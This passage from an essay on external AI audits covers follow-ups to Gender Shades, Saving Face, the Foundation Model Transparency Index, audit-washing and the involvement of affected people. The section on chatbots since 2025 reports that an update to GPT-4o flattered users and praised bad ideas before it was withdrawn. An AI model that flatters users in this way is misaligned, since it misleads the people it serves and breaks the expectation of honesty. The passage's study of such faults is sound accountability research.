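These results don't prove that outside scrutiny caused the improvements. Nobody had tested Amazon and Kairos in 2017, so both may have improved just as much from a worse start. Buolamwini and Gebru chose large, influential companies rather than picking at random, and such companies might have fixed the problem sooner anyway. IBM responded so quickly that it may already have been working on a new version. With only five companies, one unusual case could change the result.

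Amazon's later results give some support to the idea that publicity works. In an October 2019 test, after Raji and Buolamwini had publicly named the company, its system's accuracy in guessing gender differed by only 0.5 percentage points between the groups it served best and worst. That gap was smaller than before, although the two tests used different photographs and so aren't strictly comparable.

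Buolamwini and Gebru found the fault without access to the companies' internals, using the systems as any customer could, and Raji and Buolamwini checked the repairs in the same way. The outside check was also necessary, because IBM had run its own version of the test and reported an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women, about a fifth of what Raji and Buolamwini measured. IBM had counted only the answers to which its program assigned at least 99% confidence.

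Outsiders still couldn't learn exactly how the companies had repaired their systems. IBM and Microsoft stressed the importance of better training data but didn't publish enough about it for anyone else to check or copy their work.

### Repairing the part that someone tested

The named companies couldn't have just memorised the test, because the researchers had not given them the photographs. But a company can improve at one task without improving the rest of its product. In *Saving Face*, Raji, Gebru and colleagues (2020) checked for this using 1,600 photographs of 80 celebrities. They retested Microsoft and Amazon and also tested Clarifai, which no public audit had covered. The table shows the accuracy gap, in percentage points, between the best-served and worst-served of four groups defined by skin type and gender.

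| | Guessing gender | Guessing age |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 0.3 | 29.5 |
| Amazon | 0.5 | 29.1 |
| Clarifai | 19.1 | 11.2 |

Raji and colleagues suggest that public audits may push companies to fix only the tasks that auditors test. The figures fit that explanation, but there are no earlier results for age to compare them with. Clarifai had a smaller gap on age than the two audited companies, which suggests that audits are not the only influence. However, it guessed ages correctly only 55% of the time. The results do show that success on gender didn't carry over to age. A customer who had read that Microsoft had dealt with its bias problem could easily have bought its age tool and been badly misled.

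Some faults don't show up in an accuracy test. The same companies sold programs that named celebrities in photographs, and Raji and colleagues checked whom the programs could name. About 74% of the people on Clarifai's list were white, compared with 37% on a list that Microsoft had released. Amazon did not publish its list, so nobody could make the same check. In this small example of outside-the-box access, a list of names revealed a decision by the developers that a test on 80 famous faces would have missed.

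*Saving Face* also cites some evidence that inspecting a company's internal processes improves its conduct. In studies from Australia and Malaysia, tax auditors examined both the documents companies submitted and how they prepared their accounts. Companies audited this way later paid more of their taxes. This is encouraging for people who want access to AI companies' records, but most AI auditors, unlike tax offices, can't punish a company that cheats.

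Making a product more accurate doesn't always make it more ethical. To improve the variety of faces in training data, IBM built a dataset from Flickr photographs without the consent of the people in them. Better face recognition can also make police surveillance more effective. In June 2020, after widespread protests for racial equality, IBM left the face recognition market, Amazon paused police use of its product for at least a year, and Microsoft said it wouldn't sell to the police until Congress passed a law. These were much larger changes than a lower error rate. Campaigners and politicians had cited *Gender Shades* in their letters, so the audit probably helped, but it took a political movement to get the companies to give up customers.

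### What happened when researchers asked for information

The Foundation Model Transparency Index pressures companies to disclose more, which falls short of changing how their models behave. Its average score rose by 21 points between the first two editions. According to Bommasani and colleagues, about 14 of those points came from newly disclosed information, which companies provided on an average of 16.6 questions each. AI21 Labs and Writer published the carbon emissions from building their models for the first time. OpenAI added only a clarification about detecting text written by its models.

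Like Raji and Buolamwini, Bommasani and colleagues compared companies that had been named before with companies that had not. The eight companies from the first edition scored only one point more on average than the six newcomers, so being named in 2023 seems to have made little difference to a company's score in 2024. Companies more likely responded to the 2024 process, in which the researchers asked each one for a report, discussed it with them for weeks and then published a score. Some companies said they took part because their customers wanted to know how transparent they were. The researchers invited 19 companies and 14 agreed, so the results leave out those least willing to take part.

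The improvement didn't last, mainly because taking part was voluntary. In 2025 only seven companies submitted reports. One that declined said its team was too busy, and another said it did not see itself as an AI developer. A company could also stop publishing a fact it had disclosed the year before and lose only a point. The Index never had much effect where disclosure could lead to a lawsuit. On questions about outside access to training data, companies earned 20% of the points in 2023 and 7% in 2024.

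Outside questions still led the companies that answered to improve their disclosures. Wan and colleagues report that in 2025, after seeing their first scores, companies clarified, corrected or added to their disclosures on an average of 18.9 questions. Eight of the 13 companies now disclose how they protect their models' weights from theft, some of them because of the Index. The effect seems to last as long as someone keeps asking and the company has a reason to reply.

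### Chatbots since 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, within days of releasing it, after users complained that it flattered them and praised bad ideas. OpenAI had full access to the model before the release. It later explained that its tests had looked good, although some of its expert testers had felt that something was slightly off. Users with no inside access got the update withdrawn faster than any audit could have. But they could notice this fault in a single conversation, and it annoyed a great many of them at once. A chatbot that suggested slightly lower salaries to women would not produce a similar wave of complaints.

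Other findings led to fewer changes. Ahmed and colleagues' method of extracting books still worked on some chatbots after they had warned the companies, whereas OpenAI and Google did act when Carlini and colleagues recovered part of a model's weights. This may be partly because companies are more willing to fix leaks of their own secrets than leaks of other people's work, but it's also much easier to restrict an API feature than to remove a book from a trained model.

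Outsiders often can't tell whether scrutiny caused a change. Anthropic updated Claude's default instructions on voting advice shortly before NPR published its story about chatbots recommending candidates. The reporters' questions may have prompted the update, or Anthropic may have planned it for months. Companies rarely explain such decisions, as Bommasani and colleagues point out, and outsiders can't see the internal emails that would settle the matter. Brundage and colleagues say there is already evidence that developers have fixed safety and security problems found by outside assessors, but nobody can say how often this happens without knowing how many findings companies ignored.

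A fix can also stop working. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) describes an investment fund that uses a tool built on another company's language model. The provider can alter, replace or retire that model even if the fund changes nothing. A test showing that a company has fixed a bias may therefore be good evidence only for the day of the test.

### Which audits lead to change

*AI auditing* (Birhane, Steed and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 341 academic papers from 2018 to 2022, as well as audits by journalists, campaigners, law firms, regulators and consultancies. It concludes that only some audits lead to accountability, and that journalists' audits have had the most effect. Work by the news organisations ProPublica and The Markup helped end the use of an algorithm that favoured rich, urban patients when allocating liver transplants. It also helped lead to a settlement in which the US government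 made Facebook stop using one of its tools to target housing adverts.

Campaigners and lawyers also brought about changes. The British non-profit Foxglove helped to end the use of an algorithm that had set school-leavers' exam grades, and the American Civil Liberties Union got a court to stop welfare cuts that an algorithm had calculated for disabled people in Idaho. Birhane and colleagues found much less evidence of what consultancies' audits had changed, partly because little of that work is public.

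Despite this ranking, a typical newspaper investigation may achieve no more than a typical academic paper. Birhane and colleagues compared a large sample of papers with a few of the best-known newsrooms and campaign groups, which are well known partly because their work had consequences. Academic audits can also take years to have an effect. *Gender Shades*, for example, took years to affect the law. Such delayed effects may also go unrecorded.

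Birhane and colleagues' explanation for the successes is more convincing than the ranking. Audits had more effect when they named a specific product and said what its maker should do, and when the auditors took the findings to people who could act on them. Birhane and colleagues think these choices matter more than whether the auditor works inside or outside the company, or whether the audit comes before or after release. Many academic papers did no more than measure the problem. Only 14% of the abstracts about particular products, models or algorithms used the word "accountability".

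This counts against the idea that access is the main thing missing. Employees with excellent access can fail to persuade their managers, and a company can ignore an outsider who has a strong case but no audience. Still, access sometimes strengthens the case. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) describes how Twitter stopped using a program that cropped most image previews, after outside researchers found that it favoured white faces and Twitter's own team confirmed it. The company could have kept disputing the finding if its staff had not checked. The paper also discusses a Dutch system that selected students for checks on their grants. Auditors had access to data about the students, and their finding of discrimination led to redress for those affected. But a public body ran that system, and a government can be easier to embarrass than a private company.

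### Audits that make a company look better

An audit can improve a company's reputation without improving its system, which critics call audit-washing. The company might hire a friendly auditor, or ask an honest one a question so narrow that the answer is bound to be reassuring.

HireVue, which sells software for assessing job applicants, commissioned an audit of some of its tools from ORCAA, the consultancy founded by Cathy O'Neil. HireVue decided what the audit would cover. Critics later accused the company of misrepresenting ORCAA's analysis and said the audit was too general to support any specific demand. HireVue announced that it would stop analysing applicants' faces, but only after a campaign group, the Electronic Privacy Information Center, filed a complaint with the Federal Trade Commission. O'Neil defends black-box audits on the grounds that an auditor should decide whether something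 is going wrong, but this case shows that the result depends heavily on who chooses what to check.

Confidentiality makes audit-washing easier. *Outsider Oversight* (2022) warns that a nondisclosure agreement can let a company share the findings it likes and conceal the rest. Even an auditor who has full access and writes a severe report might help the company's image if the public learns only that an audit took place.

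In *Who Audits the Auditors?*, Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini (2022) surveyed people and organisations that audit AI systems and found that audits were increasingly popular but poorly defined. Without agreed standards, a company can say its product has been audited, and readers won't know what the auditor tested or what would have counted as failure.

Commercial pressure could make this worse. *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (2024) predicts that traditional audit firms, standards bodies and venture capital will shape the market for AI audits and turn legal duties into routine services that firms sell. Cheap, routine audits could be useful, but only if they check the right things.

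Publishing audit results in a comparable form might instead push companies to improve. *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* suggests that public fairness scores could let users choose services that match their values, and so make companies compete to treat people equally. *Gender Shades* worked in roughly this way, by naming several rival companies at once. But companies may fix only what the score measures, a weakness that *Saving Face* exposed.

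### Who gets to ask the questions?

The people an AI system affects are often the first to notice a fault. The Markup and ProPublica find many of their subjects through tips from the public, and The Markup has also asked readers to donate records of what Facebook showed them. But Birhane and colleagues found that most academic auditors involved affected people rarely, if at all. Even among 15 studies that looked at the communities and institutions around a system, only six abstracts mentioned interviews, workshops or similar methods. In one exception, researchers studying algorithms used in child welfare held workshops with families and front-line staff.

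Affected people who take part in an audit early can change what it examines. An auditor of a face-analysis program will probably ask whether it is equally accurate for everyone. *Saving Face* mentions transgender Uber drivers who couldn't start work because a face check locked them out of their accounts. Those drivers might ask why they had to pass a face check at all, or why any program should guess people's gender. A company could make its program equally accurate for everyone without answering either question. If affected people see only the finished report, they can object to its findings, but the auditor has already decided which faults count.

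Costanza-Chock and colleagues recommend that audits directly involve the people most likely to be harmed. They also want companies to tell people when an algorithm is making decisions about them, since nobody can complain about a system they don't know exists. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) argues that the EU needs audits by researchers and civil society as well as the official checks in the AI Act. These groups can choose what to audit, while a contracted auditor usually examines what the client or the law specifies.

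Letting users report harm is a cheaper way to include affected people. *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions* compares this to adverse event reporting, in which patients and doctors report the side effects of medicines. Because these reports come from real use, they can reveal problems that no tester thought of, but they are biased towards harms that people can see, such as insults. A user can't report that a chatbot would have suggested a higher salary if she had been called Anthony, because she never sees the answer he would get. Affected people can tell an auditor that unequal salary advice matters to them, but someone still has to compare the answers given to different users.
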